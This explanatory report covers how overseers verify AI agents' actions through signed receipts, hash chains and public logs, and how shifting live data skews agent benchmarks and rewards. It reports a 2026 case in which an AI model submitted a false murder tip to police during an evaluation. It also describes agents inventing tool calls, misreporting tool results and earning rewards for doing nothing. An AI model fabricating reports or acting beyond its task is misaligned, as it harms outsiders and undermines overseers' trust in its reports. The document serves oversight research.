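Identifiers often get lost when one change triggers another. Suppose the agent corrects the supplier's cost for item 118 and a pricing program then recalculates the selling price. The log will show the pricing program as the author of the new price, although the agent's correction triggered it. The overseer can trace the price back to the agent only if the program copies the agent's identifier into its own write.

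### How a receipt exposes alterations

An overseer can trust a log entry only as much as they trust the people who can edit it. A receipt adds a signature, which lets the overseer detect changes. It typically contains an identifier, the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the request and the response. Hashing keeps the receipt short and the contents private, and an overseer who has the original request and response can check them against the hashes.

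Some signatures use one secret key for both signing and checking, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. With others, the signer keeps one key secret for signing and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check signatures but not create them.

A signature protects a single receipt. To protect a whole series, the signer can link them in a hash chain, in which every entry's code also depends on the code before it:

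code(n) = hash(entry n, code(n − 1))

Suppose the first entry records a price of 40 and somebody changes it to 4. The first code no longer matches its entry. If the forger corrects that code, the second no longer matches, and so on to the end of the chain. But whoever keeps the log can quickly recompute every code, so the overseer needs a copy of a recent code stored elsewhere. If she saved the hundredth code at 17:00, she can detect any later change to the first hundred entries, but not the removal of entries after the hundredth, because a shortened chain is still valid. The chain also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded.

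A public log makes it harder to alter old receipts unnoticed. Many logs use a Merkle tree, which hashes each receipt and then combines the hashes in pairs until only one, called the root, is left. With eight receipts, the log's operator can prove that the third is included by supplying the hash of the fourth, the combined hash of the first two, and the combined hash of the last four. The overseer combines these with the hash of the third receipt and checks that the result matches the root. For a million receipts, the proof needs only about twenty hashes. Independent witnesses sign the root so that the operator can't quietly replace it with the root of an altered log.

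### Receipts from the agent's own software

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposes that the receipts be signed by the agent's runtime, the software that carries out the model's tool calls. When the model outputs a tool call, the runtime executes it, stores a signed receipt, and returns the result with the receipt's identifier. The model never has access to the signing key.

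The agent has to label each claim in its answer by source, for example as a direct tool result, an inference, or a statement that a search found nothing. It also cites the receipt it relies on, which a checking program then looks up. If the agent claims that Alice sent five emails but the receipt records three results, the claim fails. If the receipt doesn't exist, the agent has invented the tool call.

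Basu tested this on 1,800 prepared responses in four languages, 1,200 of which contained an inserted error. The system caught 94.2% of references to invented tool calls, 87.6% of wrong counts, and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. The checks added less than 15 milliseconds per response. Because the errors were made by editing accurate responses, the system may catch fewer of the mistakes that agents make in real work.

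According to the text of the published design, the signature protects the number of results, but the signature formula leaves out both this number and the facts extracted from the response. Someone who could edit the stored receipts could therefore change three results to five without invalidating the signature, and the checking program would then compare the agent's claim with the wrong number.

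Some agents browse the web through software that the runtime doesn't control, so there are no receipts for their individual steps. For these agents, Basu fetches every cited page again, a method that caught 78.4% of invented addresses. But the method also treats a citation as invented if the page has disappeared or its content doesn't match the agent's claim, so it would wrongly flag a citation that was accurate when the agent read the page if the page later changed.

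The receipts can expose a model that misreports its tool results, but the overseer still has to trust the runtime and whoever operates it, because an operator can sign anything. The same key is used to sign and check the receipts, so they also can't prove anything to an outsider who doesn't already trust the people holding that key.

### Tying a claim to its evidence

An agent may attach a valid receipt to the wrong claim. Suppose it reads a price of 40 on a supplier's page and later reports a price of 45 with a link to that page. The link works and the log records that the agent read the page, so an overseer who checks the link and the log separately may miss the mismatch.

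Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, address this by computing one hash from several things at once:

- the exact claim and its position in the agent's answer
- the exact passage that the agent cites
- the version of the source that the agent read
- the ordered record of everything the agent did up to its answer

If someone moves the receipt to another claim, another run or a later version of the source, the hash no longer matches. The source version lets the overseer check the claim against the text the agent saw, even after the source has changed.

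In a test with 1,280 such substitutions, the system detected 1,275. It caught 99.2% of the receipts moved to another claim. A system that stored the citation and the run record separately caught only 18.0% of these, or 22.7% when both had the same run number. Checking a receipt took about half a millisecond, while rerunning the agent's task to see whether it produced the same record took almost 17 seconds.

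A valid receipt of this kind doesn't show that the passage supports the claim. Hu and colleagues built 16 claims that shared enough words with their sources to pass a simple word-overlap test, and the system accepted all 16. Under that test, "the price is 40" would pass with the source "the price is not 40", because the source contains every word of the claim. A stricter test that also checked for contradictions still accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims in a separate set of 384 pairs.

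The system also assumes that the software running the agent and recording its observations can be trusted. The hash uses no secret key, so someone who could replace the whole record could compute a new hash to match. An overseer who keeps her own copy of the original hash would detect the replacement, but not a record that was false from the start.

### Receipts from the service that received the call

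Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, moves the signature away from the agent's side altogether. The service that receives a call signs the receipt, as a notary who was present might certify a contract. The system, called Sello, works as follows:

1. The agent calls a service and presents an authorisation token, a signed file that shows what it may do. The token also contains an encryption key that belongs to the agent's owner.
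2. The service carries out the request or refuses it.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, hashes of the input and output, and a status of "success", "error" or "denied".
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it, and sends it to a public log.
5. The owner later asks the log for every receipt linked to the token, checks the signatures and the proofs of inclusion, and decrypts the contents.

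The agent can't substitute a different encryption key, because that would invalidate the token's signature. Neither the agent nor its operator can forge a receipt without a service's private key.

After a timeout, the runtime can record only that the call timed out, so a receipt from the service would be particularly useful. A payment service, for example, can record that it charged the card. Figuera recommends that services send receipts to the log in the background, so a receipt may appear some time after the action, and its absence doesn't immediately show that the charge failed.

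The log also assigns its own time to each receipt, which helps if someone steals a service's key. The thief can put any time in a forged receipt but can't change when the log accepted it. Once the service revokes the key, owners reject every receipt signed with it that the log accepted after the revocation. Forgeries logged between the theft and the revocation still pass.

In tests on a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one about 0.28. At a similar speed, an owner could check 100,000 receipts in roughly 32 seconds. These times exclude network delays because the tests used a simulated log on the same computer.

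Figuera acknowledges that no service had adopted Sello, and that services have little reason to do so unless someone requires it. Figuera compares Sello with seven similar projects and credits none of them with having the receiving service sign. But the same paper describes how Signet, one of the seven, lets the called server sign its responses with its own key, so the idea isn't unique to Sello.

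Sello can't confirm a claim such as "I changed nothing else", because actions on a service that doesn't issue receipts don't appear in the log. The log's operator might also withhold receipts. If it returned only ten of twenty matching receipts, those ten would still pass every check. The owner can reduce the risk of withheld receipts by downloading the entire log or by having services send receipts to several independent logs.

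Counting receipts can also understate what an agent did. To stop a service from passing off one event as several, Sello treats receipts as duplicates if they come from the same service and token in the same second and have the same action type, input and output. If an agent sent the same message twice in one second and got "OK" both times, the owner would count only one message.

### What a valid receipt leaves open

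| | Basu | Hu and colleagues | Figuera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the receipt | The agent's runtime | The software that runs and records the agent | The service that received the call |
| What it ties together | A tool call and its result | A claim, its source and the steps that led to it | A call and its result, as the service recorded them |
| What the overseer must trust | The runtime and its secret key | The recording software | The service, its private key and the list of services' public keys |
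| A problem it can miss | An operator who signs false receipts | A genuine passage that doesn't support the claim | A call to a service that issues no receipts |

Suppose the shop's price service signs a receipt for the agent's call at 14:03. If the overseer trusts the service, the receipt proves approximately when the call arrived and how the service responded. It doesn't prove that the agent made the right change. A call that mistakenly set item 181 to 40 would produce an equally valid receipt, and the overseer would notice the mistake only by comparing the request with the manager's instruction.

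The receipt also doesn't prove that the price changed. If the service signs "success" before the database has finished the write, and the write then fails, the signature will still be valid. The shop could avoid this by signing only after the write is final and adding the new version number to the receipt. Sello allows extra fields like this. The overseer could then match the receipt to the entry for version 8 in the database log.

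Even then, the receipt is evidence only about 14:03. The colleague's change to 45 at 15:10 doesn't make the receipt false, but the overseer needs the later log entries or another query to find out whether the agent's price lasted.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026, an AI model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Separate sets of records showed who had sent the tip and what happened to it afterwards.

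Anthropic was running a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a police page with a tip form for an unsolved murder. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. It asked the police to get in touch, left the name and contact fields empty, and submitted the form.

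Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), which quotes the company's account at length, notes that the page contained no description of the killer. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting "anything destructive", but did not prohibit submitting forms. Anthropic believes the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

Anthropic's test logs showed that the model had submitted the form. They couldn't show whether a detective was following up the tip, because any follow-up would have happened inside the police department.

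Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the police didn't know about Claude's false tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in their website's tip records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The police gave the time of the tip as 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The form contained no name or contact details, so the police relied on Anthropic to identify the sender.

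An overseer with only Anthropic's logs would have known that the tip had gone out, but not that detectives never saw it. If she had instead asked the homicide detectives, they would have said they had received no tip, and she might have wrongly concluded that the model had sent nothing.

A receipt signed by the police website could have proved that the form arrived, but not what the spam filter did afterward. Accounts differ on what the filter caught. The Associated Press reported that the submission itself was marked as spam, while Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the tip entered police records and its notification email went to spam. If the filter caught only the email, anyone who opened the tip records could still have read the tip. Officials didn't explain what triggered the filter.

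Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes the cases it covers as having had "minimal real-world impact". For the false tip, the evidence for this comes from the police records, because the company's logs end when the tip was submitted.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

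The two organisations also give different dates for when the police found out. The police say they were notified on 7 October, but according to a note in Anthropic's report, the company shared its finding on 8 October. Bot Mutiny cites a TechCrunch report that may explain the difference. According to TechCrunch, Anthropic notified the police on the 7th and met with them the next day.

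## Grading agents when the right answer keeps changing

The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from a test on real web pages. Developers test agents by giving them many tasks and scoring each result automatically. When a task depends on a live system, the right result can change before the agent starts.

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a way to score each one. In some tasks, the agent answers a question, and a program or another language model compares its answer with a stored one. In others, the agent has to change something, and a program checks whether the final state meets the required conditions. The scores can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it attempt many tasks and making the actions that earned higher rewards more likely.

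Suppose a developer writes the task "find the price of item 118" in March, when the price is 50, and stores 50 as the answer. By December the price is 45. An agent that looks up the price and answers 45 fails, while one that skips the lookup and repeats 50 from its training data passes. The outdated answer raises both the false-fail rate (how often correct work fails) and the false-pass rate (how often wrong work passes). Checking sooner after the agent finishes doesn't help, because the price changed before the agent started.

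### How quickly benchmarks go out of date

Mind2Web, a benchmark from 2023, compares agents' actions with recorded visits to websites. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) examined 650 of its tasks and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated recordings. Their replacement, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks, 75 of them newly written, on 136 live websites. It has no stored answers. Instead, a language model lists what each task requires, picks out the important screenshots and decides whether the agent succeeded. The model's decisions agree with those of human reviewers about 85% of the time.

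OSWorld, released in April 2024, tests agents on a virtual computer, mostly with ordinary desktop programs. Only about 10% of its tasks rely on live web data, according to the research group Epoch AI. The developers spent over 400 hours checking the tasks before release, but XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) says about ten people then spent roughly two months fixing more than 300 reported problems. Many of these were unclear instructions or overly strict checks, but some arose because websites had changed. Speedtest.net had removed an export feature that one task required, and a car rental site had started making visitors prove they were human. The team rewrote some checks to look at a page's address instead of its internal structure, and extended some booking periods from four months to more than eight.

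Repairing a benchmark makes old and new scores hard to compare. Epoch AI points out that fixing a task that was impossible raises scores even if agents haven't improved. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) describes a plan to release every change to its benchmark as a new version and archive the old ones, so that earlier results still make sense.

More recent work has the same problem. *RMSWeb* (2026) dropped 55 of the 643 tasks in WebVoyager, another live-web benchmark, because they were outdated and updating their dates wouldn't fix them. In *WebFovea* (2026), 13 of 100 stored answers no longer matched the live site or used a different definition of the quantity. The paper recommends saving a dated screenshot with each answer, which would help a developer tell whether the site had changed or the definitions differed.

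Tools disappear too: *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that 55.6% of the services in ToolBench, an older benchmark, were no longer available. Changes in a tool that still works can be harder to notice. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) repeated 246 recorded sessions on live services, and only 33% of the 938 completed calls had the same effect as before. Nearly all the others succeeded but returned something different, so a developer who watched only for errors would have missed them. The share that stayed the same was 90% for software development tools and 19–25% for searches of scholarly and government sources. Not every difference makes a stored answer wrong, since a search may return the same results in a new order.

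*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how changes to web pages affect scores. Its 77 tasks include finding a bag under $75 for full-day backpacking. The grader checks the agent's claims against the web pages it cites, as they stand at the time of grading. Huang and colleagues graded one fixed set of results three times, and the average score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. Inconsistent judging is unlikely to explain the drop, because five repeated gradings of another set differed by less than one percentage point.

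Whether these lower scores are errors depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. If a bag was within budget at $70 when the agent recommended it but now costs $80 and is over budget, the agent did its job, but a customer who follows the recommendation today will overspend. Huang and colleagues deliberately score whether the result is still valid. To check whether the agent worked correctly, a developer needs the page as it was during the run.

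### Running a reference agent at the same time

*LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) produces a new reference answer for every test. Each of its 101 tasks comes with a plan that lists the tool calls needed and includes code to extract the relevant data. When the test starts, a reference agent follows this plan while the tested agent works out its own approach. A language model then compares their results.

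For example, one task asks for the five most recently opened unresolved issues in a software project. A stored list would soon be wrong, so the reference agent fetches the current one. Experts spent about 120 hours preparing the plans, and each plan had to succeed in at least three trial runs. The best of the 18 models tested, GPT-5, completed 58.42% of the tasks. All 18 are now well behind the best models available.

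The two agents may still see different data. If somebody opens a new issue every 20 minutes on average and the agents read the list three minutes apart, their lists will differ in about 14% of runs. The longer the tested agent takes to get to the list, the more often it will fail for this reason. A developer could run the reference agent before and after the tested agent, and set aside any task where the two reference answers differ.

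The reference agent is also a language model, so it can make mistakes in following the plan. The method also works better for tasks that only read data, because if both agents have to change the same record, one may overwrite the other's work.

Mo and colleagues replace the reference run with a list of key points that a successful run must satisfy. Their judge receives this list and examines the agent's tool calls. This takes fewer resources and allows different routes to the same result, but the best judge agreed with human reviewers only about 79–81% of the time.

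### Storing the answer as code

A program can replace the reference agent when it can calculate the answer. Tamhane, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Based Agentic Evaluation for Real-Time Data Science Tasks*, propose storing a short program with each question. For a question such as "what were last week's audience sizes?", the program queries the live database during the test and calculates the answer. If someone changes how programs access the database, the stored program stops with an error, which is easier to notice than an outdated number.

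The agent may answer in a paragraph or a table, so a language model splits both its answer and the program's output into individual facts and matches them. In one example, the agent's answer contained about 14 facts and the program's output about 12, with 5 in common. Precision (the share of the agent's facts that were right) was therefore 5/14, and recall (the share of the program's facts that the agent included) was 5/12.

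Tamhane and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with those of three experts on 53 cases. They measured agreement with a correlation coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for guessing. The disagreement counts below follow from the precision and recall they report for the judge.

| What the judge received | Correlation with the experts | Disagreements in 53 cases | Tokens per case |
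|---|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | −0.379 | 36 | About 70,000 |
| Instructions in ordinary language | 0.331 | 20 | 29,200 |
| A program | 0.427 | 19 | About 24,600 |

The paper describes the rise from 0.331 to 0.427 as a 29% improvement, but it means the judge disagreed with the experts in one fewer case. Giving the judge any reference at all produced a much larger gain. Even with the program, the judge disagreed with the experts in more than a third of cases.

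The study also didn't test the method's main advantage, its programs' ability to keep up with changing data. It used an artificial database, and in the published example the program fetched a stored description of the right answer instead of calculating it.

A mistake in the program affects the score of every agent that attempts the task. The program may also query the data a few minutes before or after the agent does. If the database supports as-of queries, the developer can remove this gap by calculating the answer from the data as it was when the agent read it.

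### Putting the agent at a chosen minute

A stored state can give the wrong answer even if nothing has changed since it was saved. *What Could the Agent See at 19:05?* (Sahu and Arora, 2026) describes an invented incident at a payments service. The alert arrives at 18:42, an engineer acknowledges it at 18:47 and adds a note at 19:05, and the team resolves the incident at 20:55. If the engineer asks an agent for the incident's status at 19:05, the right answer is "acknowledged", with three timeline entries and no known cause. A benchmark that saved only the final state would expect "resolved", with ten entries and a full explanation.

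Removing records created after 19:05 isn't enough, because the incident record already existed and its later contents would reveal the future. Sahu and Arora's system rebuilds each record in two steps:

1. Fixed rules delete later comments and timeline entries, clear any field with a later date, and clear values that depend on those fields, such as how long the incident lasted.
2. A language model works out what the rules can't, such as the status at that moment, and rewrites descriptions that mention later events.

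The system does this in advance for every time when something happened, and stores only the differences from the final record. During a test it looks up the stored version, so every agent gets the same data. It also leaves out anything the person asking couldn't have seen. A product manager who receives only the summary email at 21:00 would see nothing about the incident at 19:05.

Sahu and Arora don't report how accurately the system rebuilds the past, and they say that how to validate it is an open problem. If the model leaves a hint of the later fix in a description, an agent that repeats the hint will fail even though the error was in the description. Asking an agent about a past moment also doesn't show what would have happened if it had acted then. The researchers list branching the story at a decision as future work.

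Kamiński and colleagues replay recorded tool responses instead of rebuilding records. They score whether an agent's calls achieve the required effects, not whether its final answer matches a stored one. Replaying responses keeps the data fixed, but a call with no matching recording returns an error, so a correct new approach can fail.

Human reviewers checked all 750 of one model's results. They agreed with about 95% of the grader's passes but only 74% of its verdicts overall. Since the model passed about half of its tasks, the grader must have failed roughly a third of the runs that the reviewers accepted. Some of these false fails may come from missing recordings, and others from incomplete lists of acceptable tools. A grading method that removes drift can therefore still have a high false-fail rate.

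### Making the change part of the test

The methods so far try to stop changes in the data from affecting the score. *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether agents notice changes. It simulates six real cities with a virtual clock. At set times, roads become congested, places close or the weather changes, whatever the agent does. Because the developers wrote the schedule, they know the right answer at every moment.

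Some tasks come in a fixed version and a changing version, with the same request and starting conditions. In one task, an agent has to arrange a group dinner, and Restaurant A initially meets everybody's requirements. In the changing version, Restaurant A becomes unavailable while the agent is working, and Restaurant B extends its opening hours. An agent that never rechecks will recommend Restaurant A, which was right when it looked but is no longer available.

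Zhou and colleagues tested nine models. The best scored only 38.0% on basic tasks such as identifying or finding a place. When conditions changed during the task, performance fell by 70.3% in one setting and 79.3% in another, compared with matching tasks in which nothing changed. A common failure was not getting updated information after a change that mattered. Each pair of tasks starts from the same conditions, so a difference in initial difficulty can't explain these drops.

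The scripted events don't respond to the agent, though. In a real shop, a colleague who sees the agent lower a price may raise it again. The clock also advances with the agent's actions, so a model apparently loses no time by thinking for long between actions, although it would in a real city.

### Copies that reset

Developers can avoid most drift by giving every run its own copy of the system, restored to the same starting state. *WebArena Verified* keeps the packaged websites of an earlier benchmark and adds checks of the data behind the pages. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaces live services with 31 websites that its developers run themselves, including email, banking and team chat. For each task, a program checks the final state against an average of 27 conditions.

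A copy of a system can change while the agent works on it. In *OSWorld 2.0*, an email or chat message can arrive during a task and change what the agent should do. The best agent tested, built on Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the 108 tasks, though newer models may do better. One common failure was that agents missed information that arrived partway through.

Resetting is especially useful in training, because a developer can try two different actions from the same state. In *Davinci-Tool*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on 30,395 successful runs that programs had verified. They then restored states from the middle of other runs, let the model try alternative actions, and checked the final outcomes to decide which action it should prefer. On a customer-service benchmark, the model's score rose from 52.4 to 85.1 after the initial training and to 88.2 after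 the comparisons. The later gain is small, but the method doesn't require anyone to judge each step.

In their artificial environments, Yuan and colleagues also replace any task whose requested change is already in place at the start. Otherwise, an agent could earn a reward for doing nothing.

Copies also protect outsiders. The false tip would not have reached the police if it had been submitted on a copy of their website. Copies also still work when a developer turns off live internet access, as Anthropic did after the tip.

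But a copy of the tip form wouldn't have shown what the department's spam filter did with the tip. A copy also leaves out bot detection, service failures and colleagues who edit the same records, unless the developers build them in. The real website also keeps changing after somebody copies it. *TimeWarp* (2026) points out that meaningful changes to websites usually take a long time, so measuring how agents cope with them on the live web would require repeated experiments. Developers can use copies to test several designs at once, but only designs that somebody has built or saved.

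An agent that passes tests on copies of a system may therefore still need a limited trial on the real one. A developer can start by giving it read-only access, so that it can't overwrite anybody's work.

### What drift does to scores and rewards

Let p be the share of tasks that an agent really completes, f the false-fail rate and g the false-pass rate. The agent's average score is

(1 − f)p + g(1 − p)

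Suppose a careful agent completes 60% of its tasks and a hasty one completes 50%. If f is 0.15 and g is 0.05 for both, both agents score below their true success rates, but the careful agent still scores higher. The formula is equivalent to g + (1 − f − g)p, so if two agents have the same f and g, and f + g is less than 1, the better agent has the higher expected score.

The order can change if drift affects one agent more than the other. Suppose the careful agent takes longer because it checks its work. By the time it finishes, the reference answer is more likely to be out of date, which raises the careful agent's f to 0.35.

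| Agent | Really completes | f | g | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Careful, with equal drift | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Careful, with more drift | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.41 |

The careful agent falls behind once its f exceeds about 0.28. More tests won't correct this, because they make the average more precise without removing the bias.

Such a bias does more harm in training than in a ranking. Suppose one model checks its work in some runs but not in others, and the two kinds of run have the same success rates and grading errors as the two agents in the table. The runs without checking earn an average reward of 0.45 and the runs with checking earn 0.41, so training teaches the model to stop checking, which lowers its real success rate from 60% to 50%.

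Equal drift is less harmful, but it still shrinks the measured difference. With f at 0.15 and g at 0.05, a real difference of 10 percentage points is measured as 8, and a developer needs about 1.6 times as many runs to detect it equally reliably.

Changes to the system during a test can favour fast or slow agents, depending on when grading happens. If the reference answer dates from the start of the test, slow agents are more likely to be wrongly marked down, because the system has had longer to change before they answer. If a program checks every agent's final state at midnight, the agents that finished first are at a disadvantage, because other people have had the most time to undo their work.

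Grading all agents at the same time removes some of these differences. Huang and colleagues ran three agents again 30 days after their first runs and graded each round together. The scores showed no systematic decline, and the ranking stayed the same. *RMSWeb* likewise ran all its models within the same period. Neither approach helps if one agent's work goes out of date faster than another's. For example, an agent that recommends products on short sales will lose more points by the next week than one that recommends products with steady prices.

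Graders can also separate claims that are wrong from claims they couldn't check. In EverydayBench, when the grader can't open a page, it treats the claim as unverified instead of false. A training program could leave out runs with inconclusive checks rather than give them a reward of zero. But if most of those runs involve long tasks on busy systems, the model will get less practice at those tasks.

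Developers can check whether drift favours one agent by grading the same finished runs again later. If one agent's score falls by three points and another's by eight, their ranking may depend on when the runs are graded. A person can then compare a sample of the new failures with pages saved during the runs to see which results were right when the agent produced them.
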